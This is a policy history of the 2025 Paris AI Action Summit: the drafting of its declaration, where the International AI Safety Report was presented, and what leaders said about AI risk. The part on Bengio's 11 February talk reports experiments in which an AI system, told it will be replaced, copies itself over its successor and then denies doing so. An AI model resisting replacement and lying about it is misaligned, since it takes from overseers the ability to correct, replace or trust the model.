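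The best record of how the Paris declaration was drafted comes from the EU, whose member states had to approve the text before the European Commission could endorse it for them. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note to the member states' ambassadors, gives the main dates. The Commission announced on 19 November 2024 that it intended to endorse the summit's statements, and on 2 December the Council authorised it to negotiate. National officials then discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025.

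A draft existed before any of those discussions. *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024) described one on 13 December for MLex, a regulatory news service. At that stage, the hosts apparently hoped for a consensus on a system of AI governance and a new global forum, with contributions from the OECD and the network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

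When drafting of the declaration began in Paris, the International AI Safety Report had been finished for eight days, but the UK would not publish it for almost seven more weeks. The drafters did have the interim report, which had been public for nearly seven months and already covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

In *Leaked*, the AI policy newsletter Transformer printed in full a draft of the declaration dated 30 January. The draft gives the number of countries as "XX" and lacks the three footnotes in the French presidency's copy of the final declaration. Apart from that, the differences are trivial, and Transformer rightly described the two texts as identical for practical purposes. The drafters had therefore settled the substance of the declaration by 30 January, one day after the report's publication.

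Governments could still comment, however. The Austrian Parliament's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in its register of EU documents, lists written comments from Austria dated 31 January. On 4 February, the Commission submitted what it called the final version, revised to reflect the delegations' feedback. Hersey (2025) reported the same day in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* that the drafts had again become less ambitious on human rights, jobs, the environment and governance. The UN now featured more prominently in them, and the OECD less.

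EU governments had little time to approve the statement. The Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that voting opened on 5 February with a deadline of noon the next day. After two extensions, it closed at 19:09 on 6 February with every delegation in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Only Italy attached a comment, saying it wanted to know more about the public interest platform before joining. No EU government used the vote to record that the text did not address catastrophic risk.

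The Council reissued the text on 7 February, but one sentence in paragraph 4 still differs from the final declaration. It says the signatories "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", whereas in the final declaration they take note of discussions in international forums. But the leaked draft of 30 January already has the final wording. Either the drafters changed the sentence and later changed it back, or two versions were circulating at once.

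The change was probably made because the mapping was not published, and not because of the report. Singh and Verdier explain in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the summit's working group on governance, which they co-chaired for India and France, had compiled a review of existing initiatives. The review relied on what the organisations said about themselves, which the group could not verify, so the co-chairs decided not to publish it. A sentence advertising the mapping would have drawn attention to a document that most readers could not see.

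The safety paragraph is word for word the same in the leaked draft, the Council's version and the final declaration. But the sentence on mapping shows that the hosts could still change the text after 7 February, more than a week after the report came out. The timetable is a good explanation for why the report's findings did not set the declaration's direction, but it does not explain why the declaration never names the report. Everyone involved had known since Seoul that the report was due before the summit, so the drafters could have left room to mention it.

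### Whether the United States removed the risk language

Donald Trump took office as US president on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit, and his government did not sign the declaration. It is natural to suspect that American pressure also removed the language on risk. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who was in Paris, reports something close to this in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for a British security think tank. By his account, the *Times* wrote during the summit that Washington had demanded a statement without any reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. (Existential risk is the most extreme part of catastrophic risk: the possibility that humanity dies out or never recovers.)

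The declaration is poor evidence for this explanation. It refers to the UN several times, calls for the UN Scientific Panel, includes a passage on AI and energy, and has the word "sustainable" in its title. If the United States made all three demands, the hosts refused two of them and lost the American signature. The draft of 30 January did not mention existential risk, so there was nothing on that subject to remove.

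Other accounts of the American objections are narrower. A *Times* article, reposted by Storyfa as *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, describes opposition to "inclusive and sustainable" AI and to phrases such as "taking into account international frameworks", but does not mention existential risk. Heise's *AI summit in Paris*, citing Politico, also identifies "inclusive" and "sustainable" as the obstacle. Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reports that the United States gave no official reason. The demand about existential risk is thus the least well supported part of the story, and it would also have changed the text least.

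American pressure could still have affected the declaration earlier, between the change of government and 30 January, and some safety content was cut during drafting. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, compared the final text with an early draft. In the draft, the signatories committed to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from earlier summits, but in the final text they merely note those commitments. The final text also omits the draft's mention of the work of the network of AI safety institutes.

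American influence more likely explains the cut concerning the network, since the United States chaired it and its new government had other priorities. But Hersey doesn't say who asked for either cut, and companies or other governments could also have had reasons to dislike monitoring. He quotes nothing from the early draft about biological weapons, loss of control or the report. The draft was stronger than the final text on following up companies' promises, but that doesn't amount to endorsing the scientists' findings.

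The French plan of November 2024 is better evidence, because it predates the second Trump administration. It lists the "legitimate risks and concerns" about AI as misinformation, bias, threats to citizens' rights, malicious use, lack of transparency and a wider digital divide. "Malicious use" could include a biological attack, but nothing on the list covers loss of control. France named the recommendations of the UN's advisory body on AI and the goals of the Global Digital Compact as possible guides for the summit's work on governance. It did not name the interim report, which had been out for six months.

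France circulated this plan three weeks after Trump won the election, but it is hard to believe the hosts were anticipating his views when the plan's three main intended results were inclusive AI, sustainable AI and global governance. The declaration has the same priorities and the same neglect of catastrophic risk, and the simplest explanation is that France had chosen both before Washington asked for anything.

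## Where the report was presented and discussed during the Paris week

Negotiators had nearly settled the declaration before the Paris week began, but the International AI Safety Report could still reach governments there through talks and panels. Modern Diplomacy's *Global Insights on AI Safety* (2025), published on 6 February, described the report as "set to be formally presented" at the summit. Bengio presented it in Paris at least twice that week. The two talks with a known date and place were both outside the Grand Palais, where the summit took place.

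### The days before the summit

Bengio gave the first talk on Thursday 6 February at the École normale supérieure (ENS), one of France's most selective universities. The main record is an AFP story, which The Standard published in Kenya as *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). Bengio mentioned familiar harms such as fake content online, then discussed the report's three main catastrophic risks. He said evidence was steadily appearing of risks like biological attacks and cyberattacks, and he feared that in the longer term people could lose control of AI systems.

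Bengio also said a good deal that isn't in the report. He called for heavier regulation, which the report's rules did not allow it to recommend. He said he was most scared that humanity could disappear within ten years, whereas the report mentions extinction only as something some experts fear and gives no date. Anyone who relied on the AFP story would have had trouble telling the report's findings from its chair's opinions.

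Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, chaired the board of the ENS, which hosted two days of summit events the week after Bengio's talk, according to Fondation de l'ENS's *AI in the city*. AFP did not report who organised the talk, which took place four days before the summit opened.

The official plan had an obvious place for the report on those same days, at the conference at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. In its press kit, the French government promised that the week would begin with "the latest known and universally recognized academic elements" on AI, and gave this conference as its example. Bouverot opened it to a packed lecture theatre. Dawn's *Scientists' conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* (2025) reported that Thierry Coulhon, the institute's president, told the scientists they were responsible for equipping world leaders with their insights. The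 institute counted more than 3,800 participants over the two days, including people from the UN, the OECD, ministries and embassies.

However, the programme in Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *AI, Science and Society* has no session on the report. Bengio spoke in the plenaries on the afternoon of 7 February, but the programme gives only his name, so it is unclear whether he discussed the report. This would have been a useful audience for it because several other speakers did not share his worries. Michael Jordan of Berkeley, who was in the same group of plenaries, had dismissed claims that AI would soon surpass humans in all areas as "hype and hysteria" the previous day.

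That morning, the OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which hosted the report's secretariat, had held an official side event on the same campus about risk thresholds, one of the report's open questions. Speakers included people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the OECD's nuclear agency. The organisers cited the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds, but the full agenda, in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, does not include the report.

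The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference on the same two days, at the OECD's headquarters. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the report's senior advisers, both gave keynotes. According to a summary by ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, Bengio spoke about the scientific benefits of AI and the risks of autonomous agents. Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), an attendee's account, says that the event mainly brought together people already committed to AI safety. If Bengio did mention the report, most of his audience would already have known about it.

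AI Safety Connect, a nine-hour event for invited guests, also took place on the afternoon and evening of 9 February. In its list of the week's events, the OECD mentions panels there on international cooperation, the work of safety institutes and safety at the leading AI companies. There is no record that anyone brought up the report, though someone probably did, given those subjects and the length of the event.

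John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York who had contributed to the report, heard Bengio present it and recalled the talk a week later in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* (McDermid, 2025). By his account, Bengio covered capabilities, risks and ways to reduce those risks, and said his biggest concern was how fast AI had advanced even since the writers finished the report. In the discussion afterwards, people raised cyber security, the concentration of power in a few organisations, and AI systems that act on their own. They generally agreed that reducing the risks would take policy as well as science and engineering. McDermid gives neither a date nor a venue, so this could be the ENS talk, Bengio's plenary or a third presentation.

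### The former ambassador's remark

The best-known exchange about the report took place at "Governing in the Age of AI", a forum held by the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's policy organisation. Bengio sat on a panel called "Advancing the Science of AI Safety" with Alondra Nelson, a former AI adviser to President Biden, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs and ambassador to the UK.

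Fu thanked Bengio for the "very, very long" document, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. She said the Chinese translation was around 400 pages and that she had not finished it. The BBC thought she was poking fun at the report. A summit summary on AI for Good, a UN platform, later shortened her remark to "TL:DR" ("too long; didn't read").

This was unfair to her. *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by her own institute, Tsinghua CISS, leaves out the joke but reports her saying that the report had received much attention in China. She also singled out as particularly thought-provoking the report's statement that the decisions of societies and governments will determine which path AI takes. The institute had an obvious interest in making her sound gracious, but the two accounts are compatible. Together they suggest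 that the joke was friendly and that she had read part of the report and took it seriously.

Fu and Bengio then disagreed about open-source AI, which the report covers at length. Fu argued that people are more likely to find and fix a system's problems when anyone can inspect it. Bengio answered that criminals could misuse open systems, although he conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's open model than in ChatGPT. This is one of the few exchanges in the Paris record in which two people argued about a specific question in the report, rather than praising the report or regretting how it was treated.

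Sources disagree slightly about the panel's date. Fu's institute gives Monday 10 February. Zhao, in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together* (South China Morning Post), also says Fu spoke that Monday, and describes the panel as a closed-door event. The BBC says the panel took place "ahead of" the summit, which began on 10 February.

The forum probably also had more ministers present than any other event that week where the report was discussed. McDermid, who attended the forum and its dinner, doubted that he had ever been among so many current and former ministers from so many countries. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, and Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, both spoke. McDermid doesn't say how many of the ministers listened to Bengio's panel. If the forum was on the Monday, the heads of state and government had a separate dinner with Macron at the Élysée that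 evening.

### The official programme of 10 and 11 February

The French government planned a forum for 10 February "focused largely on solutions offered by artificial intelligence". The press kit's and the French Foreign Ministry's outlines of the two days do not mention the report. Neither outline lists individual sessions, so the omission on its own is only weak evidence that the report was not discussed.

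McDermid's account is better evidence. He spoke in the Grand Palais on a panel about trust, governance and the AI industry's commitments, where the report would have fitted best. Audrey Plonk of the OECD chaired the panel, which also included a Japanese vice-minister and a research executive from the AI company Cohere. He says the speakers reached no firm conclusions but welcomed more work with experts on the safety of software. As a contributor, McDermid had good reason to mention the report if the panel had discussed it. He also describes Bengio's presentation separately from what he calls the "summit proper".

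Alistair Knott, a computer scientist from Wellington, New Zealand, calls the forum "a rather cheesy media event" with a few low-energy panels in his slides, *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reported cautionary voices inside the Grand Palais, but its examples were labour leaders worried about workers.

The leaders spent much of their time in private. On Monday, Macron hosted European heads of state and government and company bosses at the Élysée before a working dinner, according to the European Commission's schedule. Nobody appears to have announced or described an agenda item about the report for either event or for Tuesday's plenary.

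Some of the people behind the report did attend the summit. Knott lists Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell among the experts at what he calls the "Summit for big cheeses", alongside political leaders and the heads of the large AI companies. They could have discussed the findings informally with a president or prime minister, but that would have depended on luck and personal access, unlike a discussion that a government had put on the agenda.

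The report almost certainly had no slot in the leaders' plenary and no prominent slot in the forum. A small session in the Grand Palais on the Monday is harder to rule out.

### Side events on the last day

On the afternoon of 11 February, Bengio presented the report at an invitation-only event in the offices of a law firm. Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, organised the event with Microsoft and Impact AI, an association of companies. According to the programme in Renaissance Numérique's *AI Evaluation & Learning from High-Stakes Industries & Technologies*, he had ten minutes from 5.45 pm, between a former French prime minister and an hour-long panel.

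This is the best-documented talk about the report in Paris because the event's rapporteur wrote a summary, *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* (Van de Blankevoort, 2025). She wrongly states that the UK released the report at the summit, but she quotes the speakers at some length. Bengio explained that the report makes no recommendations and sets no priorities. He stressed how unexpectedly fast AI had advanced in the previous few months and how much scientists disagreed about what would come next.

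He spent some of his ten minutes on loss of control, describing experiments in which an AI system reads that a new version will replace it, tries to copy itself over the new version, and then denies it. He took this to show a sense of "self-preservation". The report is more careful and says it's unclear whether existing systems have goals in the relevant sense. As at the ENS, he also added his own advice, this time that companies would invest enough in safety only if they had incentives such as legal liability.

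The panel then brought together Audrey Plonk again, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Denise Wong of Singapore's AI safety institute, and Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a group that includes companies and charities. All four agreed that the most pressing problem was the lack of a global scientific consensus on AI's risks and on how to assess and reduce them. The report they had just heard about was meant to help supply that consensus, but only Wong seems to have made the connection, when she called it a first step. Finlay wanted international scientific institutions with clear procedures for establishing consensus, but the summary doesn't include her view on whether Bengio's group already was one.

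The panellists discussed one of the report's main findings, that tests of AI are inadequate. Crampton said she could count the companies with an established business in independent AI testing on one hand, or maybe two, and suggested learning from how other industries had built such services. Plonk wanted companies and countries to report AI incidents in a standard way. She also rejected calls for deregulation she had heard during the summit, and argued that safety and prosperity should go together. The panellists treated the report more as a step towards better testing and cooperation than as a warning, and in Van de Blankevoort's summary none of the four discusses biological attack, cyberattack or loss of control.

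In Paris, Knott attended a workshop on the national AI safety institutes, with speakers from the American and French institutes. Speakers there also called the summit "a wasted opportunity" and said that they should have heard more about the report. They wanted companies to present their safety procedures for others to criticise, and politicians to act on technical proposals. Because these specialists had come to Paris for the summit, their complaint supports the view that the report had no major session.

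The workshop may have been an official side event at the Sorbonne on the morning of 11 February. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, organised that event around the idea that scientific consensus on the main risks is the key to governing AI properly. The match is uncertain because Knott gives no date and mentions the United States, while Sorbonne University's *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks* listed the British institute and, subject to change, the French one and the EU's AI Office.

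He also went to an event held by China's new AI safety association. Its speakers included Yi Zeng, who had been China's nominee on the report's advisory panel, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. Knott's notes on Yao include the line "International AISI reports are welcome", where "AISI" stands for AI safety institute. This could be a compliment to Bengio's report, which came out of the British institute, or a general remark about reports by such institutes. The notes contain no other possible mention of the report. Yi Zeng talked about the UN's role in coordinating international initiatives, and other speakers called for the United States and China to cooperate.

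Little is recorded about most of the other side events on 11 February. The French government's plan for the day included an exercise in which 250 to 300 AI designers and security experts would practise handling a cyber crisis involving AI, and the Paris Peace Forum's *The Forum's Program* includes a meeting on cyber risks from AI. Neither description mentions the report.

### The "back room"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was in Paris, wrote in his RUSI commentary that discussion of the report was "relegated to a back room". Transformer's writer, who was also there, said the report was "quite literally pushed into a back room". Neither writer gives a date, a speaker or the name of a session.

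Transformer and Ó hÉigeartaigh may mean different places. Transformer calls the occasion a side event. Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to mean a room at the summit itself, because he contrasts the back room with presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks, which he says took place offsite in hotels.

No documented session fits both descriptions. Bengio's talk at the law firm was a side event during the summit, but its organisers invited him, and the French hosts had not pushed him into it. The ENS talk was too early. The Tony Blair Institute's forum was full of ministers and hardly a back room. A small, unlisted session in the Grand Palais would suit Ó hÉigeartaigh's wording best, though nothing else confirms that there was one. The two people who used the same image may have seen the same room, one may have picked up the phrase from the other, or it may have been going around among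 disappointed visitors.

There is some reason not to take either account too literally. Both say that the hosts dismissed existential risk as science fiction, and Transformer attributes this to Bouverot. According to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025), she said at the opening that it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world" of applying AI. She may well have had existential risk in mind, but the quoted sentence does not mention it. Ó hÉigeartaigh also writes that discussions of risk were "excised" rather than deprioritised, which is too strong given McDermid's panel in the Grand Palais.

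Three other accounts add less than they seem to:

- Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster, says that the summit pushed the report into "one of many side events and ignored it completely". But Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, never says that he was there and names no event, so he may be passing on what others told him. He also says that companies' voluntary commitments weren't a theme in Paris at all, although McDermid's panel was partly about them.
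- Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet say in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the summit "sidelined" the report's scientists. They describe banners in the main hall reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and Campos's organisation, SaferAI, co-hosted an event at the OECD that week, so at least one of them was probably in Paris. But they mention no back room, and they wrongly date the scientists' agreement to write the report to Seoul. As Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) confirms, the first announcement came at Bletchley.
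- Knott was certainly in Paris and took notes at several events, which makes him the most useful of the five on what people said. He doesn't mention a back room either. In a second set of slides, Knott, in *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, recalls that the report was supposed to inform discussion at the summit and adds: "As we saw, that didn't happen!" He goes too far if he means the whole week, but he is right about the main sessions as far as anyone can tell.

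All of these writers wanted governments to do more about AI risk, and Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that he had expected more from Paris. The summary on AI for Good is more favourable to the summit. It praises the summit's approach to security as pragmatic and based on "tools not rules", but it also describes the report as "somewhat out of kilter" with the event, so both critics and admirers of the summit thought the report did not fit in. The account of the back room comes from only two people.

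### Who heard the findings

| Date | Occasion | Audience | Did the report come up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Bengio's talk at the ENS | Journalists; others not recorded | Yes, he presented it |
| 6–7 February | AI, Science and Society | Over 3,800 researchers, students, firms and officials | Unknown, though Bengio spoke |
| 6–7 February | IASEAI conference | Mostly people committed to AI safety, plus a livestream | Not the subject of Bengio's keynote |
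| 9 February | AI Safety Connect | Invited guests | Unknown |
| Probably 10 February | Tony Blair Institute forum | Invited guests, including ministers | Yes, on Bengio's panel |
| 10 February | Forum in the Grand Palais | Almost 1,000 people | No record of it |
| 11 February | Leaders' plenary | Leaders and invited guests | No record of a session on it |
| 11 February | Renaissance Numérique | Invited guests | Yes, Bengio presented it |
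| Not recorded | Safety institutes' workshop | Not recorded | Yes, speakers wanted more on it |
| Not recorded | Chinese association's event | Not recorded | Possibly, in one remark |

The report probably reached its largest audience through news coverage. AFP's story, which covered Bengio's warnings about biological attack, cyberattack and loss of control, reached newspaper readers as far away as Kenya. The BBC mainly reported that the report was very long and that Bengio, its chair, disagreed with a former Chinese diplomat about open-source AI.

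Among people with some power over AI policy, the report reached officials from safety institutes and the OECD, at least one large AI company, and perhaps a number of ministers. Several already knew about it. Kyle had co-written its foreword, the OECD had a nominee on its advisory panel, and Microsoft had reviewed the text. The governments that knew least about the report were more likely to be represented at the Grand Palais, where nobody is known to have presented it.

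No published account describes heads of state or government discussing the report's findings with each other. This is only weak evidence that they didn't do so at the Élysée, because the meetings there were private and guests rarely publish what is said at such events.

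## What the French hosts and other governments said about the report

The leaders' private talks in Paris left almost no record, so the best evidence of what governments thought of the report is their public statements. The French government praised it in writing before the summit. At the summit, Macron did not mention it in his speech to investors, nor did India's prime minister or the president of the European Commission in their addresses.

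### French support in writing

The warmest French statement came from Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, in the UK government's press release of 29 January 2025. She called AI safety "a crucial foundation for building trust and fostering adoption" and said scientific research should guide the work. She also praised Bengio and his team and said their work had to continue "in the long term in the general interest".

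Chappaz valued safety because people will not adopt a technology they don't trust. She and Peter Kyle gave much the same reason in their foreword to the report. In the press release, Kyle said he expected the report to help decision-makers "seize the opportunities of AI", though he added that safety "must be baked in from the outset". Building trust is a good reason to welcome the report, and it suited a summit about adoption, but it applies more to some parts of the report than to others. A government that wants the public to trust AI will want to fix biased or unreliable systems, but may see little to gain from a public discussion of AI-aided pandemics.

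In the press release, neither minister mentioned any of the report's specific findings, and Chappaz did not commit France to anything. According to the notes at the end of the release, the UK would keep providing the secretariat until the report had a long-term international home. The release contains no French offer to take over the secretariat or share its cost.

Still, Chappaz's statement shows that the French government knew about the report and that the minister responsible for AI was not hostile to it. This rules out the simplest explanations for the report's low profile in Paris.

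### Science, solutions and standards

The summit's press kit comes closest to a French explanation. In its page on trust in AI, the French government treated the science begun at Bletchley as groundwork for technical solutions and common standards. The standards were meant to keep countries from diverging and to encourage high levels of safety everywhere. On this reading, the leaders did not need to spend time on the report.

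The kit circulates as a copy on a document-sharing site, but there is little doubt that it came from the Élysée, the French president's office. IEU Monitoring (2025), a website about EU affairs, reprinted a background text that it credits to the Élysée. Long passages match the kit word for word, but the reprint does not include the page on trust.

The French didn't quite regard the science as finished. They wrote that Bletchley had "sparked an effort to establish" a scientific consensus, which leaves open how far the effort had got. Guillaume Poupard, the envoy for trust in AI, wrote on the same page that it was important to use science to understand the risks. A week before the report came out, the French Foreign Ministry listed "scientific foundations" among the things the summit would help to establish. The French seem to have thought that scientists could continue their work while politicians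 started on the next task.

This division of labour is a problem because a safety standard has to specify what developers should test and which results are good enough. Bengio and his colleagues had found that existing tests miss many problems, and they listed sensible risk thresholds among the open questions. The experts openly disagreed about loss of control. A defender of the French plan could reasonably answer that poor tests are a reason to build better ones, and that governments don't have to wait for scientists to agree. The evidence dilemma supports that answer. But the answer is also a reason to start the summit's work on solutions with the report's findings about testing, and nothing in the kit suggests that the hosts planned to do so.

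The kit also hints at a second reason, the report's origin. France wanted AI governance to include more countries. In the kit's section on governance, the French government listed the Bletchley summit among several parallel initiatives that together made for a complicated and "often insufficiently inclusive" landscape. By its count, only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives, and 119 took part in none. It wanted to put the UN's Global Digital Compact into practice instead, with companies and civil society involved. France could easily have seen a report commissioned by the UK, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, as another insufficiently inclusive initiative.

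This is an inference, since the kit contains no criticism of the report. The French government also wrote that it preferred coordinating existing governance initiatives to relying on a single one. That approach would have left plenty of room for Bengio's group.

Macron was clearest about which risks he had in mind in his editorial at the front of the kit, where he wrote of "risks and legitimate concerns" about the reliability of information, the protection of rights and people's access to AI. None of these is a catastrophic risk. But he put trusted AI first in his list of priorities and linked it to the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and elsewhere in the kit his government promised not to avoid any subject, including the safety of models.

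### "From science fiction to the real world"

At the opening of the summit, Anne Bouverot called for moving on from science fiction. Critics took this as a dismissal of existential risk. If they were right, the remark could also have been a criticism of the report.

According to China Daily, Bouverot also said in the speech that AI development should fit in with the ecological transition, and she urged participants to concentrate on applications that serve the public interest. She had used the same science fiction image in her introduction to the press kit, where its meaning is clearer. She wanted to "demystify" AI and its complexity, "in a shift from science fiction to reality", and she promised a week of showing what people could do with AI in all fields. There she was talking about public understanding, since many people know AI mainly from films and the summit would show them how it is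 actually used.

The report is an unlikely target, because Bouverot's own government had described the work begun at Bletchley as science, and Chappaz had praised Bengio's team less than two weeks earlier.

It is harder to rule out that Bouverot meant existential risk by "science fiction." The phrase is a common put-down for the idea that machines might escape human control, and she must have known how it would sound at a meeting that had started out as a safety summit. Steph Wright recalls in *The Paris AI Action Summit*, an eyewitness account on a Scottish AI website, that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also used it, ending the opening keynote with a call for science and not science fiction. Banners in the main hall had nearly the same words, so the phrase was evidently a slogan of the event.

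The slogan doesn't account for a risk that is hypothetical but that some scientists take seriously, which is how the report describes loss of control. Bouverot could have moved on from the films without implying anything about the scientists, but listeners who had not read the report had no way to distinguish the films' scenarios from the scientists' concerns.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, used the same image to make nearly the opposite point. In the United Nations text of his speech, he says that AI has already gone from "the stuff of science fiction" to a powerful force that is transforming the world, and that people are not ready for the future. Bouverot also acknowledged people's worries. Three days after the summit, in *Bending AI development towards shared progress* (2025), she wrote that AI's rapid development was bringing "a mix of hopes and fears".

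### The leaders' speeches

Macron didn't mention the report or AI safety in the speech that closed the first day at the Grand Palais, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025). Speaking to an audience full of entrepreneurs and investors, he announced 109 billion euros of private investment and spent most of his time on why companies should build AI in France. He said France had 35 sites ready for data centres and would train 100,000 data scientists a year instead of 40,000. He also said it had nuclear electricity to spare, and contrasted the "drill, baby, drill" of his friend across the ocean with "plug, baby, plug". He promised simpler rules, faster permits, and protection for copyright, human creativity and children. He left "smart regulation" and the public interest for the leaders' meeting the next day.

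On 11 February, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Emmanuel Macron at Paris AI summit*, Macron drew three messages from the summit: it was time for rapid innovation, the world had to build trust, and international governance mattered. Agence Europe reported that he wanted a "framework of trust" to protect privacy and creativity and stop anyone from using AI for mass control. Mass control is a serious danger, but it involves people misusing AI rather than losing control of it. Neither account records Macron mentioning the report, though both are short and could easily have left out a sentence thanking Bengio.

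Macron had an obvious reason to avoid the subject of catastrophe, since a warning that AI might help someone start a pandemic would have undermined his efforts to attract AI companies. Landi (2025) reported in *‘Long live AI’*, for the *Independent*, that he was pushing these companies to choose France over the UK, the United States and China. CSIS likewise concludes that he used the summit to present France as Europe's leader in AI.

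Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, gave the clearest spoken version of the French argument in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025). She called Paris the third summit on AI safety. She pointed out that three generations of more powerful models had appeared in little more than a year, and that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within another year. She said past summits had laid the groundwork for safety and built "a shared consensus that AI will be safe", but this one was about action. She mostly meant investment, and said the EU would add 50 billion euros to the 150 billion that industry had pledged.

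Her sentence about consensus is hard to reconcile with the report. If she was predicting that AI would be safe, there was no such consensus, since Bengio and his colleagues had found that no existing safeguard could guarantee safe behaviour. More likely she meant that governments had agreed to make AI safe, which is roughly what they did at Bletchley and Seoul. Either way, she treated safety as a topic for earlier summits thirteen days after scientists had described the main safety problems as unsolved.

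*AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, concludes that competition had replaced safety as EU leaders' main concern. This is a fair description of their emphasis, but von der Leyen also defended the EU's AI Act as a single set of safety rules and said that safety was in the interest of business, before she promised to cut red tape.

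Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and the summit's co-chair, talked more about risks than either of them. He began his opening address by saying that an AI app asked to draw someone writing with their left hand will probably draw a right-handed writer, because most of the pictures in its training data show one. According to the text published by his office, PMO India, he went on to mention cyber security, disinformation, deepfakes, job losses and AI's use of energy, all of which the report covers.

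Near the end, Modi came close to discussing loss of control. He said that some people worried about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but that only humans held the key to their future, and that this sense of responsibility had to guide them. This resembles the report's conclusion that the future of AI depends on the choices people make. The report presents the idea as a reason to prepare, while Modi seems to have meant it mainly as reassurance. The idea is also common, so he may not have taken it from the report.

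In *PM Modi’s Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit*, Modi (2025) welcomed a new AI foundation and a council for sustainable AI, and offered to host the next summit. He also spoke of "unity in vision and unity in purpose" on the day that the UK and the United States refused to sign the declaration. His office's summary of the summit, *AI is writing the code for humanity in this century* (PMO India), listed "safe and trusted governance of AI" last among the themes participants had discussed.

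China sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing as President Xi Jinping's special representative. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), an official summary of his speech, reports that he called for "AI for good" and better global governance. He recommended the Global Initiative for AI Governance, which Xi had introduced in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. He also spoke of safeguarding security. The usual Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so he may have been closer to the report's subject than the English suggests. The summary does not mention the report, although China had nominated a member of its advisory panel. Fu Ying, who no longer spoke for the government, made the friendliest Chinese comments about the report that week.

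JD Vance, the US vice-president, was the most explicit about safety. In his address to the plenary, Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, said that his subject was AI opportunity and not AI safety, which he dismissed as the title of an earlier summit. He made four main points:

- American AI would remain the best in the world.
- Too much regulation could kill the industry.
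- AI had to stay free of ideological bias.
- AI would create jobs.

None of these is about catastrophic risk. Vance also said that AI would never replace human beings, whereas the report treats large job losses as a risk for which evidence was starting to emerge.

He also told the leaders that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, a line the *Spectator* used to introduce its transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. But he said this did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window", as quoted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, an approving opinion piece by Hodges (2025).

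Politicians rarely cite scientific reports in short speeches, so their failure to name this one is only weak evidence of what they thought of it. Their near silence about its main risks is stronger evidence, because they did discuss other risks. Modi, for example, said that an AI app asked to draw someone writing with their left hand would most likely show them using their right. Only one of the report's three main catastrophic risks, cyberattack, came up in Modi's two speeches, von der Leyen's, or Macron's on the first day, and that was in Modi's passing mention of cyber security.

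### Why the UK and the United States did not sign

The UK, which had commissioned the report, refused to sign the summit declaration. A government spokesperson said that the UK agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough into the harder questions AI raises for national security. The spokesperson also pointed out that the UK had signed agreements on sustainability and cyber security in Paris. The official reasons only partly support reading the refusal as a protest on the report's behalf.

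The British complaint about national security overlaps with the report, which covers AI-aided biological attacks and cyberattacks. Both are national security problems, and the declaration addresses neither. But the spokesperson did not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control, and "national security" could just as well have meant military AI or competition with China. The spokesperson also did not mention the report, although the British government had published it thirteen days earlier and it would have supported the objection.

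Perhaps the spokesperson wanted to keep the statement short. The government was also moving away from the vocabulary of safety, and later in February it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK may also have mainly wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington and then looked for a respectable reason, but its stated reasons don't settle the question. It never presented its refusal as a defence of the report, and the text it refused to sign praises the Bletchley summit as essential.

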